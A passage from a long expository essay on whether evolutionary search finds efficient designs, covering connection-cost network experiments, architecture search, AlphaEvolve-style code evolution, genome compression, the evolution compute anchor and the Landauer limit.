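Penalizing connections made the networks more accurate, even though it can't raise the best possible score. Perfect networks also exist among the tangled designs with many connections, but the search had trouble finding them. Networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to get right, and a mutation in one module doesn't change the others. To collect 50 perfect networks for the test of adaptation, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the penalty (a 45% success rate) and 320 without it (16%).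 This partly supports the weak claim, since the penalty nearly tripled the success rate but more than half of the runs still fell short.

The modules came from selection against connection costs. When mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, but connections had no cost, the networks did not become modular. The modules began as a by-product of selection for low connection costs (a spandrel, in Gould and Lewontin's terms) and later proved useful when the task changed. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also produce modules within modules. Without these costs, this hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

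### Energy costs in a changing environment

In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) compared two theories of brain size. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals cope with change. The expensive brain hypothesis holds that brains can grow only where animals have enough energy to support them.

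The experiment simulated animals that searched a grid for food and had to tell edible items from poisonous ones by colour. A population of 150 animals evolved for 400 generations. Evolution determined the connections, starting weights and learning settings of each animal's network, and each animal then trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Offspring inherited the starting weights but nothing their parents had learned. In half the experiments, every animal used the same amount of energy per step. In the other half, energy use rose in proportion to network size, so an animal with a network twice the original size used one extra unit per episode, the value of one item of food.

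The size charge produced smaller networks in all four environments tested, which had one to four seasons. The animals' net food intake did not change significantly, although 20 runs per condition may have been too few to detect a small loss. The number of seasons had no significant effect on network size without the charge, but with it, networks were smaller in the four-season environment than in those with one or two seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues' explanation is that animals gathered less food in the more seasonal environments and so could support only smaller brains, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts.

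This was a weak test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis. In each run, four colours always marked edible food and four always marked poison, and the seasons changed only which colours were present. An animal that had learned all eight colours had nothing more to learn, so a bigger brain would have helped it little. The penalty also affected structure less than in the retina experiment. Networks that evolved with random fitness showed much the same relation between size and structure, which suggests that the structure was mainly a by-product of size.

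### The same constraint with gradient descent

Evolution shaped the wiring in both of these experiments, so neither can separate the effect of the cost from that of the search method. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) trained their networks with gradient descent alone. They gave 100 units positions in a three-dimensional box and penalised strong, long connections by adding a term to the error. The penalty also depended on how easily signals could travel between two units through the rest of the network. The networks had to remember the location of a goal and then choose a move towards it.

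The trained networks developed several features of the cerebral cortex together. They were modular, with short paths between modules. Units with similar functions lay close together, many units responded to a mixture of features, and the networks used less activity to do the task. Gradient descent produced these features too, so finding them in a real brain is evidence of pressure to limit wiring, but much weaker evidence that Darwinian search is especially good at finding efficient designs.

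The search method may still affect the outcome. Clune and colleagues mention an older experiment in which a network that learned under a penalty for long connections became modular, and a later study that failed to reproduce this with other learning procedures.

### Architecture search

In the late 2010s, researchers used a great deal of computing power to automate the design of image classifiers. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search under the same conditions. Every network was a stack of repeated modules, and the search chose the wiring inside a module and the operation at each step. A mutation rewired one input or replaced one operation.

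The evolutionary search kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it picked 25 at random, copied the design of the most accurate one, mutated the copy, trained it by gradient descent, and removed the oldest network in the population. Because every network is eventually removed, a design can't survive for long on one lucky score unless its copies also train well. Each run trained 20,000 networks and used 450 graphics processors for about a week.

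Evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning, though by the end their designs were about equally accurate. Both methods beat random search. At full size, the evolved networks needed less arithmetic than those from reinforcement learning for similar accuracy, even though the fitness score did not penalize arithmetic. An enlarged version of the best evolved network set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

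Other searches did penalize resource use. In *MnasNet*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for classifiers that would run quickly on a phone. They multiplied each network's accuracy by (delay ÷ target delay)^−0.07 to get its score. Doubling the delay multiplies the score by 0.95, so a network twice as slow has to be about 5% more accurate to tie. Their search used reinforcement learning and timed each candidate on a real phone. It found a network 1.8 times as fast as a leading hand-designed one and half a percentage point more accurate.

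The advantage over random search was often small. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the best network found by reinforcement learning beat the best random one by just over 1%. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) improved random search by stopping the training of unpromising candidates early. This version reached an error of 2.85% on a standard image test, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading specialised method. DARTS, which represents design choices as continuous quantities so that gradient descent can optimise them, still did better. But when Li and Talwalkar let all the random candidates share one set of weights, random search achieved the best result of any architecture search on a language benchmark.

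Random search can do this well only if good designs are common, so selection helps far more when they are rare. Experts had made good designs common in these searches by allowing only modules built from operations that already worked. The retina experiment had no such restriction. Clune and colleagues generated more than two billion random networks for it, and all performed poorly, whereas evolution routinely found good ones after scoring 25 million per run.

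### A circuit that depended on one chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without a clock, the regular pulse that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step. Thompson limited the circuit to 100 cells, started with 50 random configurations and scored each by loading it onto the real chip.

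After two to three weeks and about 5,000 generations, a circuit did the task perfectly. Only about a third of the 100 cells affected its behaviour. A few of those had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them, so they must have influenced it through some physical side effect. An engineer working with standard digital parts would have ruled out such effects.

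The circuit's small size came with reduced reliability. When Thompson loaded it into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and restoring it took another 100 generations of evolution. The circuit also worked properly only within a temperature range of about 10°C. The search had scored every candidate on the same part of one chip in one laboratory, so it did not penalize circuits that depended on the quirks of that part. Thompson and Paul Layzell later tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures and evolved a more robust circuit.

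Ordinary chips use area and energy for clocks and safety margins so that one design works across millions of copies. Those margins look like waste if efficiency means only size and power, but the designs lie on the Pareto frontier if reliability counts too. The same consideration applies to the middle claim, because a brain has to work despite fever, injury and differences between individuals, and some of its apparent waste may make it robust.

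### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, with large language models making the mutations. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
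2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent's code. The original system used a fast Gemini model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, beginning with easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The database preserves variety as well as high scores, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

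Google used AlphaEvolve to save computing resources in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing capacity is still free, and that capacity then goes unused. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing where to put each new job. If the job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine scores −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine where both fractions are 0.2 scores −2.4. A machine where c is 0.1 and m is 0.4 scores lower, at −4.75, because the job would use up its memory much faster than its processing capacity. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources across Google's data centres.

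AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the code for them 23% faster than the engineers' version and cut total training time by 1%, so that code must have accounted for only about 5% of the total. In a circuit for Google's TPU chips, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, though the standard design software independently detected them at a later stage.

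A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly use the system in designing TPUs, and that the next generation will contain a circuit it proposed. It also reported that the system reduced the data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20%. The company chose which successes to publish and did not say how many attempts saved nothing. These results show that expert designs could be improved, but not how much further improvement is possible.

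### The successors of 2026

*AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) replaced the mutation step with an autonomous coding agent. AlphaEvolve's language model writes one change at a time and cannot test it first. NVIDIA's agent could read manuals, run its code, measure which parts were slow and fix its mistakes before submitting a version. Its main task was to speed up attention, the central operation of transformers, on the company's B200 chip. Engineers had already spent months tuning the attention code for that chip by hand.

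In seven days the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The final version was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the best open alternative, though in some settings there was no measurable gain. Across 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, most of which were not used in the search, it was on average 10% faster than NVIDIA's library and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4. Unlike Thompson's circuit, it did not depend on the exact test conditions, although all the measurements used the same type of chip.

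The largest single gain came from two linked changes. The code had checked at every step whether to rescale a running total. The agent made it compute the rescaling factor every time and use a factor of 1 when no rescaling was needed. This kept parallel threads in step, so the agent could replace a slow memory operation with a faster one without risking wrong answers, which score zero. Together the changes raised speed by 8.1% on one kind of attention and 1.6% on another.

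The agent saves a version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. Between saves, it can break the program and then fix it, which lets it cross fitness valleys that would stop a lineage of living organisms. On three other tasks, with equal running time for both systems, its programs were about 31% faster than those of the best earlier evolutionary system.

That search followed a single lineage, but in a preliminary test, a population of eight lineages that shared their programs every four hours reached running times 4% to 13% shorter than the best of eight isolated lineages. Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that any of these programs is optimal.

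### How blind is the search?

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as mimicking natural selection. The resemblance is closest in how it keeps and discards programs. In nature, a mutation's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to happen, and the same was true in Thompson's experiment and the retina experiment. AlphaEvolve's changes come from a language model that has learned from a vast amount of human code, so they are much more likely than random ones to make sense. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, whereas Novikov and colleagues report that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve.

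Selection still helped in their own tests. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried when they gave the model the original program every time instead of the best programs found so far. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found less benefit from selection. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six.

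Selection may matter more in longer searches. One of the nine problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell from this comparison how much selection contributed.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, so most of the effort went into branches that did not produce the best program. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted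 only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. In 13 cases this matched or beat the best score of the complete run. Unlike the evolution of organisms, these searches depend little on a long accumulation of small improvements. The language model produces most of a good design in a few steps, and much of the remaining work is tuning that design.

People also influence what the search finds by how they set up the problem. In one of the nine problems, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it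 to valid solutions. Evolving an efficient mind this way would require an evaluator that measured both general intelligence and energy use, was hard to cheat, and needed little enough computation to score thousands of candidates.

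## What evolution had to find, and what the search cost

In the retina experiment, each candidate's genome listed every connection in its network. An animal with a large brain can't inherit its wiring this way, because its DNA holds far too little information.

### A genome too small for the wiring

The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares this with the length of a list of every connection in the brain. Identifying the target of one connection among the brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells takes about 37 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10¹¹. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, and the genome is still too small by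 a factor of more than 16,000. Both comparisons assume that the whole genome is used for the brain's wiring, with no DNA left for the rest of the body.

A small animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its nerve cells. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, wired largely the same way in every member of an inbred strain. A table recording whether each possible connection between its cells exists takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

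Even a genome as large as the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections in a human brain. Selection couldn't have produced such a list either, because at its maximum rate of 600 bits per generation it would have needed 6 trillion generations.

However, a genome can hold rules, such as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours", which wires a grid of any size. The cortex seems to consist largely of repeated modules, and its visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, which suggests one set of instructions with small variations. A rule can also set a goal and leave the details to learning. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

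Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rules and relatively little from clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like their biological parents' burrows. Selection should favour such abilities, because an animal that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth is more likely to survive its first month than one that starts at 50%. Learning is worth the delay when conditions vary. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador therefore describes two nested searches, a slow one in which evolution shapes the rules for wiring and learning, and a fast one in which each animal learns.

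Zador also concludes that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. That doesn't follow from the size of the genome, because an engineer can store as many connections as the hardware allows.

The small genome does affect how efficient a brain can become. If synapses used all of the brain's energy, a single synapse would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the body's energy. That is one 25-billionth of the drift barrier in the earlier illustration, so selection can't remove one wasteful synapse. But a mutation in a growth rule that removed 1% of all synapses, without any loss of ability, could save 0.2% of the body's energy, which is 40 times the barrier. Selection can therefore adjust overall features such as synapse density, while each animal's development and learning have to adjust the individual connections.

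### Squeezing a network through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used pairs of artificial networks to test how far wiring rules can be compressed before a network stops working. The larger network did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the smaller one served as its genome. Every neuron in the larger network had a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the surface molecules that guide growing axons. Given the labels of two neurons, the smaller network produced the strength of the connection between them.

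Shuvaev and colleagues trained the larger network briefly on its task, adjusted the smaller one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the larger network from the smaller one, and repeated the cycle, 500 times for the digits. They then measured how well a freshly built network performed with no further training, as a stand-in for innate ability.

| Task | Compression | Score when freshly built | Score of an uncompressed network after training |
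|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. At the highest compression for digits, 613 numbers generated a network with 636,010 numbers. In the video game BeamRider, networks played almost perfectly from the first game, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

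Compression sometimes led to better solutions. Uncompressed networks that controlled a simulated cheetah often learned to tumble along or slide on their backs. Networks built from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran normally, and they adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by 50%. Compressed wiring from the photograph task also helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. But networks that started with wiring compressed on digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than from a random start. On the photographs, compressed networks started from a higher score but improved no faster than others.

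These experiments show that compact rules exist for some tasks, but not that selection could find them. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, and what the larger network learned fed directly back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals. Their highest compression ratio is also about 170 times lower than the brain's 600,000-fold. Larger networks might allow higher ratios, because the minimum genome size in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but a genome of that size might not encode anything useful.

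### How learning gives selection a slope

Learning can influence evolution even when nothing an animal learns passes into its genes. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a deliberately extreme simulation.

If an organism has 20 possible connections, and its network is useful only when every one of them is correctly present or absent, just one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) settings works. Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat apart from a single spike.

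Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. One makes the connection, one omits it, and one installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. Each of the 1,000 individuals tries up to 1,000 random combinations of its switches and keeps the right one if it finds it. Fitness is 1 + 19n/1,000, where n is the number of trials left over, so individuals that find the answer earlier have higher fitness.

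An individual with even one wrong gene can never succeed, and its fitness stays at 1. For individuals without a wrong gene, these rules give the following averages:

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | correct from birth | 20 |

Learning has turned the spike in fitness into a hill. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches would have no advantage if it couldn't learn, but with learning it leaves nearly eight times as many offspring as one that never succeeds. The hill is almost flat at the top, where replacing the last five switches with correct genes raises fitness by only 3%, and Hinton and Nowlan saw very little selection for doing so.

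Evolution without learning never solved the problem. Even if an individual were born with all 20 correct genes, mating with an ordinary partner would probably break up the combination, and the individual would have, on average, fewer than one equally good descendant.

The search needs fewer organisms than blind guessing but no fewer trials, since a generation runs up to a million trials, about as many as there are settings. Hinton and Nowlan's argument depends on a trial taking an animal much less time and energy than producing another animal. A programmer gets the same benefit only if testing a setting takes much less computation than building a new candidate.

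The model also simplifies by assuming that an organism can recognise the right setting when it finds it, and by giving each connection its own gene. Real learning usually improves gradually, which should make the effect stronger than it is with random guessing. Hinton and Nowlan accept that the effect hardly matters if real landscapes already have good slopes. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, argues that cooperation between individuals can also create a slope by making an incomplete set of genes worth having.

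The effect could help with the circuit layouts discussed earlier that become useful only after a dozen coordinated changes. It helps less with components, because an animal can try out different connection strengths during its life but not a new kind of ion channel.

### The computing cost of the original search

A forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 includes the best-known estimate of how much computing evolution did. Cotra wanted to know when companies could afford to train an AI with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. One of the forecast's reference points, the evolution anchor, was the total computation in all animal brains since the first nerve cells. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the three numbers behind it:

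- Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. This is a round figure, since a billion years is 3 × 10¹⁶.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time.
- The average animal's nervous system did the equivalent of 10⁴ arithmetic operations a second, about as much as a nematode worm's.

Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations. Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's estimate that the world's nematode worms perform 10²⁵ operations a second and its 7 billion people perform 7 × 10²⁴. The human population was also far smaller for most of history.

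The result depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted nerve cells instead. They estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ alive at once. Simulating one cell takes between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail, so simulating all of them for a billion years takes between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom give their published range as the speed of a computer that would finish in a year, and its lower end is about a thousand times lower than these inputs imply.

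Sempere objects that the anchor leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the game Minecraft or a simulation of the atmosphere for a billion years would add a negligible amount, at most 4 × 10²⁹ operations. But a single game world couldn't hold 10²¹ animals. If simulating each animal's surroundings took as much computing as simulating its brain, the total would double. Ahuja and Schmidt also cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating life atom by atom. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a faithful copy of nature.

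A designer could also skip much of what evolution did. Natural selection often favored traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Dangerous environments made intelligence less valuable, because an animal that dies young benefits little from learning. Shulman and Bostrom say avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they have no good way to tell which.

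Simulating a smaller population could by itself greatly reduce the computation. The number of worms depends on how many the planet can feed, but under Kimura's formula, the rate at which useful mutations arise and spread depends on the effective population size, which is far smaller. Roughly, 10,000 human brains running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 6 million years, the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, would perform about 2 × 10³³ operations. A population of 100,000 earlier ancestors, with brains a hundredth as powerful, would add about 2 × 10³⁴ over 600 million years. Together, these are about 5 million times smaller than the anchor. However, this calculation uses hindsight to follow only the lineage that led to humans, and a programmer starting with worms wouldn't know which lineage to keep.

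Actual training runs have been far smaller than any of these figures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶, though its strongest ones may have used more. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure. If training runs kept growing at the recent rate of about fivefold a year, they would reach the anchor in another 20 years.

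Cotra treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, not as the most likely requirement, and gave it a weight of 10% in the forecast. The forecast's central date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mainly to the estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, which was about 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%. By 2026, models trained with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation could complete many tasks that take a skilled person hours.

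The comparison is somewhat biased in the engineers' favor, because language models learn from text that people wrote. They start with the products of human brains and culture, while evolution started without either. Even so, the gap is strong evidence that repeating evolution is a very wasteful way to get capable software.

### Would the search succeed again?

All of these estimates assume that one run of evolution on one planet is enough to produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that looks into its origins will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result.

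Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Our existence then doesn't favour either possibility, because all intelligent beings live where intelligence evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

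Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the first rule alone, people who learn they are in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% sure the coin landed heads. Adding the second rule makes heads and tails equally likely. Applied to evolution, the second rule multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost pure reasoning.

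Those who reject the second rule need evidence that our existence didn't guarantee. Other clever animals provide some, since we could have evolved on a planet without intelligent octopuses or crows. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and the line leading to elephants about 100 million years ago. All three groups developed good memories and tool use. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving abilities like these from a simple nervous system can't be extraordinarily difficult, at least on Earth.

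The evidence leaves open how hard the earliest and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so evolving nerve cells could have taken luck, as could some obscure feature of that ancestor that later made large brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in very different forms, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. Only one living species has human-level intelligence, perhaps because the last steps are hard, or because the first species to complete them prevents others from following, as humans may have done by occupying the niche and driving other species extinct. Octopus and crow brains may also work in ways that don't scale up to human abilities.

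The timing of evolution gives separate evidence about how many unlikely steps it needed. Call a step hard if it would typically take longer than the whole time a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, and of all the planets where n hard steps succeed, only a fraction 0.8ⁿ finish that early. With seven hard steps the fraction is 21%, with 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 it is 2 in 10 billion. So evolution probably didn't need dozens of hard steps, and by the same model it almost certainly needed no more than one in the last 6 million years. But we can't tell from the timing how unlikely each step was, because on planets where every step succeeds, a step that typically takes a trillion years takes about as long as one that typically takes ten billion.

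Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate that allowing for this kind of luck could raise the evolution anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, or leave it unchanged if the abilities that matter all evolved in the last 10 million years. The human brain is therefore even weaker evidence for the weak claim than a single success usually is.

The selection effect applies much less to efficiency. A species with human intelligence and a 40-watt brain could investigate its origins as well as we can, if it could find enough food. So if measurements show that brains waste little energy, the existence of observers didn't guarantee that result.

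## The least energy a computation can use

To judge whether a brain wastes energy, we need to know the least energy its work could take. The Landauer limit gives the exact minimum for one step of computation, erasing a bit, and follows from counting physical states.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A simple memory can be made of one particle in a box with a wall down the middle. The particle stands for 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. Erasing the memory means moving the particle to the left half, wherever it started. Suppose the particle has W possible microscopic states in each half, meaning distinguishable combinations of position and speed. If it is equally likely to be in either half, it has 2W possible states before the erasure and W afterwards.

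Entropy measures how many states are possible. It equals k times the natural logarithm of their number, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The erasure therefore lowers the memory's entropy by k ln(2W) − k ln W = k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

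Q ≥ kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this limit in 1961. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.4 × 10²⁰ bits.

If erasing took less energy, a machine could turn the warmth of a room into work indefinitely. It would record which half of the box holds the particle, then let the particle push the wall into the empty half, which yields up to kT ln 2 of work. It would then wipe the record and repeat the cycle. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that making the record can in principle take no energy. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that wiping it must therefore use at least as much work as the machine gained.

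The minimum of kT ln 2 assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a more general bound of kT times the drop in entropy, or kT ln 2 for each bit lost. A memory that holds a 1 only a tenth of the time has 0.47 bits of entropy, so the minimum for erasing it is 0.47 kT ln 2. If the value is already known, a machine can in principle reset the memory without using any energy.

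Logic gates erase information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the inputs are random and the gate discards them, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.81, so the gate must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

### Measuring the limit

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) built a one-bit memory from a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, floating in water. A camera recorded the particle's position every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as if it were in a landscape with two valleys 5 micrometres apart, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, the computer lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge and removed the tilt. The particle ended up in the right-hand valley wherever it had started.

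The work varied from cycle to cycle and was sometimes below the Landauer limit, because random kicks from water molecules helped. The average fell as the cycles got slower, and extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. The predicted value is kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. In a control experiment, the computer lowered and raised the ridge without tilting the landscape, so the particle could end up in either valley and the number of possible states didn't change. The average work in that case approached 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

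The control shows that the unavoidable energy goes into reducing the number of possible states, not into moving the particle or the ridge. Both figures cover only the work done on the particle, and the camera, laser and computer used far more energy.

Other physicists have trapped the particle with a laser that switches rapidly between two nearby spots, as described in *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020). In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) also found that the average heat settles at the Landauer limit when erasure is slow.

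Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit, at −269°C. If this refers to the limit at that temperature, each operation uses about 1/72 of the energy it would use at five times the room-temperature limit. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from −269°C to a warm room. With that work included, the total is again five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling brings the bit no closer to that limit, and real refrigerators are much less efficient.

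### Speed and reliability

In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the work beyond the limit was inversely proportional to the length of the cycle. Erasing the bit in about 15 seconds took an average of 2.1 kT, three times the limit. A cycle ten times as long took 0.85 kT. To keep the excess to a tenth of the limit, a cycle had to last about five minutes. Running the control faster took almost the same extra work, even though it erased nothing.

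A smaller memory can be much faster. The particle's diffusion time between the valleys sets the time scale, and it is proportional to the square of the distance between them and to the particle's width. Shrinking both the distance and the width tenfold would make the same cycle a thousand times faster while using the same energy in units of kT.

A memory also has to keep its value. Heat jostles the particle, and the chance that a given kick carries it over a ridge of height E is roughly exp(−E/kT). If the particle gets a billion kicks a second, it will stay put for ten years on average when the ridge is about 40 kT high. Storing a trillion bits with only one expected error in ten years takes a ridge of about 68 kT for each bit. Each bit is then a trillion times more reliable with a ridge less than twice as high, so reliability takes fairly little extra energy.

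The machine doesn't have to lose this energy. The ridge in the feedback trap was 13 kT high, but a slow erasure used only 0.71 kT because nearly all the work of reshaping the landscape was recovered later in the cycle. Ordinary electronic circuits, however, turn the energy of each signal into heat. That energy must stay well above the noise, which sets a lower limit on the heat they release, as Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) point out.

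### Wires and precision

A chip sends a bit along a wire by charging the wire to a voltage V or leaving it uncharged. A wire with capacitance C holds a charge of CV at that voltage, so charging it takes an energy of CV² from the supply. Half of this energy turns into heat as the wire charges, and the other half when it discharges. Capacitance grows in proportion to length, so a wire twice as long uses twice the energy.

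A wire one millimetre long might have a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Charging it to one volt to carry a single bit moves more than a million electrons. Charging and discharging it once releases 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 70 million times the Landauer limit.

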